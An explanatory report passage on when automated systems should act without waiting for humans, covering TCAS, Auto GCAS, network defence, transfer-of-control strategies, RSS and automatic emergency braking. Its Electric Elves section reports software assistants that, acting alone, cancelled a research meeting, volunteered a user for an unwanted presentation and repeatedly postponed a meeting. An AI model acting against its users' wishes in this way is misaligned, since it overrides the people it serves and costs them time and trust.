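| 13 | – | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb"; crew keeps descending | – |

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him. When he repeated his order, he also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, though it was to their left. He did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because the system sent nothing to the ground.

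The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use their best judgement, while guidance in another ICAO document required them to avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended after TCAS instructed them to climb. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Swiss air navigation company's tolerance of night shifts with only one controller at work.

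Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a warning from seventeen months earlier, when two airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided over Japan after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to make pilots follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. In 2004, the BFU asked for clearer wording that pilots should respond to TCAS immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

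Überlingen is good evidence for deciding in advance whose instruction takes priority, but weaker evidence that machines have better judgement. Descending could have worked as well as climbing if the Boeing had not been descending too. TCAS had the advantage because it could coordinate both aircraft, while the controller had instructed only one. A car braking for a pedestrian lacks this advantage because the pedestrian carries no matching system.

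### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Even pilots who respond promptly to a warning can respond incorrectly. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up as soon as a ground-proximity alarm sounded, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by retracting the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, since pilots would hardly ever want both at once.

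The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) performs the whole escape manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software uses precise navigation, a digital terrain map and aircraft performance data to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It acts only at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

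As a rough calculation, suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Rolling level takes one second, and the 5 g pull-up then uses about 134 metres of height. The automatic system can wait until the aircraft is about 234 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. If a pilot needs two seconds to react to a warning, the warning must come 200 metres higher, at about 434 metres plus the same margin.

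Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, for example to attack a target. Many of them would still be diving safely at 434 metres, but a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would have pulled up by 234 metres. Most deliberate dives therefore end before the system has reason to act. The U.S. Air Force required the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, and activating late is one way to meet that requirement. Accurate maps and performance data also help, because without them the designers would need a larger margin and the system would interrupt more deliberate dives.

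Uber's fixed delay did not depend on how long the car needed to stop, whereas Auto GCAS bases its timing on the escape manoeuvre and starts it while it can still succeed. That is easier for an aircraft above fixed, mapped terrain than for a car, because a pedestrian can step into the road.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's figure appears alongside plans for June 2019, so it is probably several years old, and today's total may well be higher. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre and the F-16 dived towards the ground. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to help.

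Such saves are more convincing than many of the defibrillator treatments described earlier, because the system acts only when there is almost no time left for the problem to resolve on its own. The count does not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or whether that caused harm. Still, the US military is confident enough to extend its use, and the Navy will start installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week.

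### Defending computer networks

Computer security has a similar problem with time. An attacker who breaks into one computer usually tries to move on to others, and the time this takes is called the breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* gives an average breakout time of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024, with the fastest at 51 seconds. Its 2026 report gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. An analyst who takes ten minutes to review an alert is far too slow for the fastest intrusions, though quick enough for the average one.

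These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, so they do not isolate the effect of AI. But AI agents can carry out many steps of an attack without waiting for a person. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which attackers used its Claude model for an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. At the campaign's peak, the model often made several requests per second.

Defenders can let software automatically disconnect a suspicious computer from the network. This usually does little harm if the computer is an office laptop, whose owner may lose an hour's work, but it could do much more if the computer holds a hospital's medication records.

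The threshold for acting on uncertain evidence, introduced earlier, depends heavily on how the harm of a missed intrusion compares with that of a mistaken disconnection. If missing an intrusion on the laptop is 199 times as bad as disconnecting it by mistake, the software should act on a 0.5% chance that the alarm is real. If a miss on the hospital server is only twice as bad as a false disconnection, the threshold is 33%. A sensible policy might therefore disconnect laptops automatically but, for the server, require stronger evidence or first apply a milder restriction such as blocking new connections.

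Mistakes can also affect many computers at once. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified a normal Windows file as a virus. The software removed the file automatically, and large numbers of computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. Human analysts rarely make the same mistake on thousands of machines within minutes. Attackers can also exploit automatic responses by making healthy systems look infected so that the defender shuts them down.

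### Sensor faults, surprise and lost skills

The most serious objection is that a machine with authority to act can turn a faulty reading into a disaster. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after bad data from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Inagaki recognises that if a computer can take over by itself, operators may have to watch it constantly for errors, which adds to the workload the automation was supposed to reduce.

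Defenders of machine authority can reply that good design limits the effects of a single fault. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, to push the nose down only once for each event, and never to push harder than the pilots could counteract. These limits make sense for any emergency system, but a machine that needs two sensors to agree will sometimes fail to act when only one of them has detected a real hazard.

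A machine that takes control can also surprise its operator. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected a mode that made the autopilot abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down. The autopilot corrected for this as it would for a disturbance, so the pilot pushed harder, and this continued until the aircraft crashed.

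Clear displays can prevent some of these conflicts, but nobody can study a display during a two-second emergency, so it helps if the machine's response is simple enough to learn in advance. Auto GCAS always performs the same basic manoeuvre and then lets the pilot continue. An override adds protection against machine errors, but it also lets a startled person cancel a correct action. The Tupolev crew, for example, was able to ignore TCAS and did so. The choice of override depends on which mistake is more likely, so a designer needs evidence about people as well as sensors.

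The last worry is that people lose skills they no longer use. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US aviation safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilots and declining manual flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground. Auto GCAS prevents this kind of accident, so some automation may help cause emergencies that other automation has to resolve.

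But the warning concerns autopilots, which can fly for hours at a time, while an emergency system takes very little practice away from the pilot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) describes a system that can land a plane by itself in an emergency. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, but it has only one recorded activation outside testing. It worked that time, but one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

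## The view that waiting needs a deadline and a way to gain time

Auto GCAS gives the pilot the first chance to pull out of a dive, and the software takes over at the last moment if the pilot hasn't. Supporters of the fourth view think most time-critical systems should work like this. They think it is a mistake to commit a system to either asking a human or acting alone, whatever happens.

### The Electric Elves

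The best-known failure of a one-off choice involved the Electric Elves, software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave to ten colleagues in 2000. Each assistant, named Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong.

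Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask first. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at the meeting didn't know whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore limited the wait to five minutes, after which Friday decided on its own.

The time limit helped, but it led to new failures. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, though the time limit did not cause this. The assistant was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule took no account of how annoying the delays were for everyone else.

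A time limit alone forces the machine to act even when it is likely to be wrong and the mistake would be serious. In the weekly meeting case, a single longer postponement would have given the user more time to answer and done much less harm than a wrong cancellation.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the one-off choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the system follows until someone makes the decision. A step can hand the decision to a person or a machine for a limited time. It can also push back the deadline, for example by delaying a meeting for 15 minutes, though the delay has drawbacks. A simple strategy is to ask the human, wait up to five minutes for an answer, then decide alone. A longer one is to ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide alone.

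Their model compares strategies using four things.

| Part of the model | Meaning | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, Q | Average value of a decision, including the harm of mistakes | How well a person or the software judges the hazard |
| Response probability, p(t) | How likely an answer is to arrive at time t | How quickly a person replies |
| Wait cost, W(t) | Harm built up by time t without a decision | Stopping distance used up |
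| Cost of gaining time | Price of an action that slows the build-up of harm | Delay and disturbance from slowing down |

Suppose the machine asks a human, waits until time T and then decides alone. If decision quality stays constant, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_human − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_machine − W(T))

where S(T) is the probability that no answer has arrived by T. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. Each contributes the quality of a human decision minus the harm done up to that point. The last term covers the cases in which the machine has to decide at T. The formula assumes that the machine can do so instantly.

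The best value of T is often between zero, which means acting at once, and infinity, which means waiting indefinitely.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that time t has passed without an answer, and the machine considers waiting a moment longer. Let h(t) be the rate at which answers arrive at that point, given that none has arrived yet. An answer would improve the decision by Q_human − Q_machine. Whether or not one arrives, harm grows at the rate W′(t). The machine should therefore keep waiting while

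h(t) × (Q_human − Q_machine) > W′(t)

Differentiating EU(T) and dividing by S(T) gives the same rule. The harm already done, W(t), does not appear in it, because stopping cannot undo that harm.

Suppose a human decision is worth 10, a machine decision is worth 6, and waiting t seconds does 0.25t² of harm, so that harm grows at a rate of 0.5t. If the human takes 2 seconds to respond on average and is equally likely to answer at any moment, h is 0.5 per second. The left side of the rule is then 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and the machine should stop waiting when 0.5t reaches 2, after 4 seconds. If the average response takes 10 seconds, h is 0.1 per second, and the machine should stop waiting after 0.8 seconds.

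If the car can slow down, waiting does half as much harm from the start. The harm is then 0.25t, and both limits double, to 8 seconds and 1.6 seconds. The table adds a very fast human for comparison. Acting at once is worth 6 in every row.

| Mean response | Stop waiting at | Value with this limit | Value of waiting forever | Value with slowing and its own best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 40 s | 9.98 | 9.98 | 9.99 |
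| 2 s | 4 s | 8.27 | 8.00 | 9.02 |
| 10 s | 0.8 s | 6.16 | −40 | 6.30 |

A deadline prevents a disaster if the human is slow and makes little difference if the human is fast. Slowing down adds about 0.75 in the middle row, before subtracting its own penalty. It adds much less in the other two because a fast human doesn't need the extra time and a slow one probably won't answer within it. Scerri and colleagues also found that gaining time helps most when the chance of a prompt answer is neither very high nor very low.

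Nobody answers in the first few tenths of a second, so h starts close to zero and a machine following the simple rule would give up immediately. The designer therefore has to compare the total expected utility of different limits. If the human in the middle row never answered during the first second, but then responded as before, asking with a 4-second limit would still be worth about 7.2.

The cost of waiting can also rise suddenly. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor belt on which each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera sees it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes by default. For an ideal decision-maker, delays of up to 380 milliseconds did not increase the average cost per part. From 400 milliseconds on, every decision was late, and the average rose from 0.03 to 7.52.

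With a cutoff that sharp, waiting until just before the deadline is safe only if the machine's response time is predictable. A trained program that made the same decisions began to miss deadlines earlier because its response time varied. It typically responded in 3.7 milliseconds, but under load about 1 in 100 responses took 67 milliseconds or longer. A designer therefore has to subtract the machine's slow response time, rather than its typical one, from the time allowed for the human.

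### What happened after the fix

The new version of Friday calculated the best next step for each situation, including where the user was and how long the meeting had been delayed. Its design also effectively prevented it from postponing the same meeting a fourth time. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious failures happened again. Most of the remaining errors were small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

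In the calculations, much also depends on whether the user is likely to answer. For a small meeting with the user at their desk, the expected value was 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for asking and waiting forever, and 41.9 for asking with a time limit. Adding a postponement raised the last figure only to 42.05. If the user was away from the department, a postponement reduced the expected value from 31.4 to 28.0.

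Scerri and colleagues then generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of them, the best strategy transferred the decision more than once. When harm built up slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it built up quickly, the best plan was usually to ask briefly and then take the decision back. Longer strategies were useful mainly when harm built up at a moderate rate. The problems used the model's own assumptions, so the results don't show how often real systems need such strategies.

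### Slowing down while deciding

A car can gain time by braking gently while it checks a hazard or waits for a person to respond. In the earlier example, a car stayed at 54 km/h while it spent 3 seconds checking and asking, and it hit a pedestrian who had come into view 60 metres ahead.

Suppose instead that the car starts braking at 2 m/s² as soon as it detects her, and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond to each command. The time budget grows from 2.4 seconds to 5.2. After the same 3 seconds of checking and asking, the car has slowed to about 32 km/h, and hard braking stops it nearly 11 metres short of her. If the alarm is false, the car has lost some speed but has not made an emergency stop.

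Gentle braking gains less when the hazard is close. If the pedestrian comes into view at 35 metres, the budget grows only from about 0.8 seconds to 1.2. The machine therefore has to start slowing while it is still unsure. This conflicts with the rule described earlier, which delays gentle braking until the time to collision falls to about 2 seconds and so misses the period when slowing gains the most time.

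The Tempe crash shows how much time early slowing could gain. Uber's software first classified Herzberg as an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact. If the car had slowed at 2 m/s² from that point, a rough calculation from the logged speeds puts it about 38 metres from her at 27 mph when it recognised the danger, instead of 22 metres away at 43 mph. It could then have stopped even with the one-second pause and the old jerk limit. But a car following this policy might also slow for many harmless objects beside the road, and the Tempe log cannot show how many.

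Two expert responses in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favour this kind of caution, stressing early adjustment when the signs of danger are incomplete or ambiguous. Regulators already distinguish degrees of braking. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a driver model from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The model sets comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and maximum braking at 6 m/s², so the car can respond more mildly before it brakes at full strength.

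A machine can also use the extra time to think. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests robots on tasks with a time limit. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% in real time. Its score rose to 23.3% when the test made computation effectively 10 times faster, and to 46.1% at 100 times. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time, so the agent's slowness explains only part of the gap.

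### Choosing a speed in advance

The car can also gain time before any hazard appears by driving slowly enough that it could still stop. Suppose a child could step out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. Detection and brake build-up together take 0.5 seconds, and the car can then brake at 7 m/s².

| Time the car needs before it slows | Highest speed at which it can still stop |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s (detection and brake build-up only) | 41 km/h |
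| 1.5 s (with a one-second check) | 27 km/h |
| 3.5 s (with three seconds for a human answer) | 14 km/h |

A designer who wants a human to confirm every emergency stop would therefore have to accept a car that passes parked vans at 14 km/h, because at 41 km/h there is no time to get confirmation, even if the car's software requires it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, build this idea into a general rule for driving. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets the minimum distance a car should keep from the one ahead:

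d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The response time, ρ, limits how long the car may hesitate. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds in which it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. The car can use those seconds for checks and requests for help, but it must have kept a longer distance beforehand to allow for them.

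A car travelling at 54 km/h towards a stopped car needs a distance of 26 metres if its response time is 0.5 seconds, and almost 60 metres if it is 2 seconds. These figures assume that the car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during the response time and then brakes at 7 m/s² (b).

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition that the car can check instantly, paired with a "proper response" that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, checked by theorem-proving software, that the rule for cars travelling along a lane prevents collisions within the model.

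The proof assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than b_f. If it brakes harder, the rear car may hit it. Setting b_f very high would remove that risk, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values. They make a similar compromise for hidden hazards, because a car that had to allow for the worst case behind every parked van could hardly drive.

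RSS also assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, and treats sensing errors separately. It requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the car has priority. In Tempe, this rule would have helped only if the software had recognised that Herzberg was moving into the car's path.

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) of Ulm University combine RSS with a fallback. Their car can plan its movements on a remote server, which saves computing power on board but adds a delay. In 500 simulated tests, 99% of responses took at most 0.319 seconds with on-board planning and 0.450 seconds with the server. The car may use the server while the road ahead is safe at the slower response time.

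If the situation is no longer safe at that speed of response, but the car still has time to switch back, it enters a "guarded" state, in which it prepares its own planner but switches only if the situation gets worse. Preparation cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. In eight drives on real roads, the danger passed without a switch 7 times, and the car had prepared its planner before a dangerous situation 6 times. The situation went straight from safe to dangerous another 4 times. The engineers had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to provoke more critical situations, so these counts don't show how often each case would arise in normal driving.

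Dehler and colleagues' use of the 99% figure is less convincing. A system that plans ten times a second would produce a late plan about once every ten seconds. They accept this because the next plan follows 0.1 seconds later and will probably be on time. That is reasonable if delays are unrelated, but a failing network can delay many plans in a row.

### Learning when an expert is worth the wait

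In the field of learning to defer, researchers train systems to recognise which cases to hand to an expert. Much of the early work left out how long the expert would take. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model whose uncertain answers go into a queue for human review. The system should defer only if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the total loss from deferring, including the extra delay for later cases.

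Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and the model is 90% sure, so the expected penalty for answering is 1. If a review carries a penalty of 0.4, deferring is worthwhile only while the added congestion contributes less than 0.6. The system should therefore defer this case if the experts are free but answer it itself when the queue is long. The same would apply to a remote assistance centre if a storm made hundreds of cars request help at once.

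Such a system also has trouble learning how reliable it is. It gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the case and an expert reviews it. If it becomes confident too early, it stops deferring cases and never detects its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues therefore set its estimated accuracy below what its record suggests until it has received more reviews. In their tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made a difference only when experts fell behind.

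Their experts always give the right answer, and each waiting case adds the same penalty in every round. Neither assumption suits an emergency, where people make mistakes and harm can accelerate. Other researchers relax different assumptions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the available experts may change from case to case, and the system consults one only if the expected improvement exceeds the fee. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also lets the experts' skills drift, so the best one to ask may change over time.

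A better answer is useless if it arrives after the fallback has taken effect. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives an example in which a language model recommended "reject" when it answered quickly and "accept", the better answer, when it reasoned first. The system could use the better answer when the deadline was longer, but the fallback replaced it when the deadline was short.

### Uncertain estimates and risky delays

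The main practical objection is that designers rarely know the functions in the model. Suppose a designer in the earlier example expects an average response time of 2 seconds and sets the best limit for that, 4 seconds, but the real average is 10. The strategy is worth only 4.2, less than the 6 from never asking. The opposite mistake, setting a limit of 0.8 seconds for a human who averages 2, also loses value but does less damage, leaving the strategy worth 7.2.

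Scerri and colleagues found that small changes in the costs they had chosen barely affected Friday's behaviour, but in other ranges small changes had large effects. A car maker may discover such problems through crashes rather than through the few badly timed meetings that can reveal them in an office.

Decision quality may also fall during the wait. *LAVQA* (2025) considers a remote operator who chooses a manoeuvre from a video image. The car carries out the choice only after a delay, so the operator has to judge whether it will still be safe by then. A gap in the next lane may have closed by the time the car moves. People with a good overall view can also lack local detail. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, point to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of software agents perform worse.

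Some machines have no safe way to gain time. A pilot close to V1 cannot pause the take-off, and an implanted defibrillator cannot slow fibrillation while it waits for advice. Even a car can create a hazard by slowing down. A car travelling at 36 km/h clears a 20-metre junction in 2 seconds, but if it brakes at 2 m/s² while crossing, it takes almost 2.8 seconds and spends longer in the path of crossing traffic. Drivers behind may not expect it to slow, and stopping in a traffic lane creates further risks.

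People also adapt to a machine that gains time by inconveniencing them. Some users of the Electric Elves started arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. This did no harm in an office, but pedestrians who learn that a car slows whenever it is unsure might step out in front of it more, and the car would then need extra time more often.

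## What false braking and missed braking cost on the road

The four views would be easier to compare if everyone agreed on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a miss does. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) offers the best evidence, because it faces the same kind of decision as Uber's software and millions of people drive with it. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of the cars, pickups and vans they sell in the United States. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they have now done so for vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research group that US insurers fund.)

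### How a car decides to brake

A typical system tracks the road ahead with radar, a camera or both, and computes how urgent the situation is. One measure is the time to collision. Another is the required deceleration, the steady braking that would just avoid a crash. For a stationary object at distance d and a car travelling at speed v, it is

a = v² / (2d)

The deceleration needed to avoid hitting a stopped car equals the speed divided by twice the time to collision, so for the same time to collision, a car going twice as fast has to brake twice as hard. If the stopped car is 1.4 seconds away, a driver at 50 km/h needs to brake at about 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, the driver needs nearly 10 m/s², which is about the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

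Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, and their systems usually warn the driver first, sometimes brake lightly, and then brake hard. Most systems hold back or stop braking if the driver steers sharply or presses the accelerator hard, since either suggests that the driver is already responding to the danger. Uber's suppression window applied even without such evidence. But driver input can be misleading, because a startled driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake looks much like one who is accelerating out of trouble.

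Steering also explains why AEB is more difficult at high speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, while braking time grows with speed. The table assumes a stationary obstacle and braking at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
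| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

At 30 km/h, the system can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer clear and a crash is nearly certain without braking. At 100 km/h, it has to brake about 0.8 seconds before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits to see whether the driver does, it can no longer stop in time.

### Crashes that AEB prevents

The largest field study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). WardsAuto reports that the analysis used about 2.1 million of those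 crashes.

PARTS (2025) found that vehicles with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. These figures understate the benefit because a crash that AEB made milder still counts as a crash. PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), examined injuries and also found significant reductions.

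The results for people outside vehicles are much weaker. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and other non-motorists. Jessica Cicchino's earlier IIHS study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), looked at pedestrians alone and found about 25% fewer crashes, but no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the average reduction in crashes may overstate how many deaths these systems prevent.

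On the test track, too, 2025 models still cannot consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light, according to preliminary tests described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. But NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it on every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models.

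### Being hit from behind

If AEB brakes hard, the car behind may not stop in time. Cicchino found in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017) that cars with forward collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars without them, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often.

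Every rear-end crash involves a striking vehicle and a struck one, so the two percentages are based on roughly similar numbers of crashes. By that estimate, AEB prevented about five crashes for every two it added. False alarms did not cause all the added crashes, because a car that correctly stops short of an obstacle can also be hit from behind. The study also covered early systems, at a time when few of the cars behind had AEB.

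Many crash studies cannot detect whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) makes a car more likely to be hit from behind. Police reports do not show how far each car travelled, so researchers often compare the crashes AEB should prevent with a type it should not affect, commonly crashes in which the car is hit from behind. If AEB makes those crashes 20% more common, a true reduction of 39% in striking the car ahead will look like 49%.

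### Complaints about Tesla and Honda

Drivers call unexplained automatic braking "phantom braking", and NHTSA has investigated it in vehicles from several manufacturers. The table shows the complaints the agency had received when it opened or expanded three of these investigations.

| Vehicles | Date | Number of vehicles | Complaints | Alleging a crash | Alleging an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
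| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | February 2022 | about 416,000 | 354 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 | 6 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, more model years | April 2024 | about 3 million | 1,294 | 31 | 50 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,125 | 106 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

Most of the Tesla complaints described braking while a driver-assistance feature such as adaptive cruise control was on, so they do not cover only emergency braking. NHTSA closed that investigation on 2 July 2026 without finding a pattern of collision risk, according to BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026), a post by a company that sells Tesla accessories. By then the investigation covered about 695,000 vehicles.

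NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the Honda investigation as a preliminary evaluation. Two years later, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which studies more closely how often the problem occurs and how dangerous it is. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) adds reports from Honda and other sources, bringing the totals to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Injury incidents may outnumber crashes because abrupt braking hurt some people without a collision.

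Honda suggested that some owners did not understand the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them the braking was normal. Carscoops reports that owners of CR-Vs and Accords also lost an eight-year lawsuit over the braking. Honda admitted in court that the system was imperfect but argued that this alone did not make it legally defective.

On these figures, about one CR-V or Accord in 2,300 drew a complaint. That rate is a poor measure of how often the cars braked without a hazard, because most drivers never write to a regulator, and those who do may be describing one event or twenty. Some may have complained about correct braking for a hazard they did not see. The complaint data also omit the miles driven and the number of crashes the same software prevented.

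The Insight and Passport investigation allows a rough estimate of how many cases NHTSA's own complaints leave out. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints to the agency and 412 reports known to Honda, but only 475 in total after removing duplicates, so at most 43 appear on both lists. If complaints to the two were independent, the number of affected vehicles would be about 106 × 412 / 43, or roughly 1,000. The real number is probably higher, since someone annoyed enough to write to Honda is also more likely to write to NHTSA.

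Publicity can inflate the complaint count. NHTSA lists a reference number for each of the 1,294 CR-V and Accord complaints and appears to assign these numbers in order of arrival. The numbers span a range of nearly 600,000, but about 200 of them fall within a range of 3,000. Such a burst is much more likely to come from news of an investigation than from faulty software in ordinary driving.

### What the UN and US rules require

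UN Regulation 152, which applies to new cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, is meant to limit both false and missed braking. If the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the danger appears too suddenly for that, the warning may come when braking starts, so the requirement does not delay the braking. For pedestrians, the warning may always come that late.

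The regulation also requires a way for the driver to interrupt the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency can count, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Manufacturers must design the system to avoid braking where a driver would see no collision coming. The system must work at speeds up to 60 km/h, but near that limit the regulation allows the car to hit a stationary vehicle at reduced speed, which lets manufacturers design the system to start braking later.

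The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, is stricter about misses. A car must warn and brake for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, it must not touch the target. Some pedestrian tests are run in the dark. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration in both tests. The standard also bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may deactivate itself in certain situations.

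The tests put more pressure on manufacturers to prevent missed braking than false braking. A car has to avoid the target in every run, and NHTSA rejected a request to let it pass by succeeding in, for example, five runs out of seven. A system that succeeds in 99% of runs would still have an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20. A cautious manufacturer will therefore build in some margin, most easily by making the car brake earlier. Only two test scenes check for false braking, and manufacturers know both in advance.

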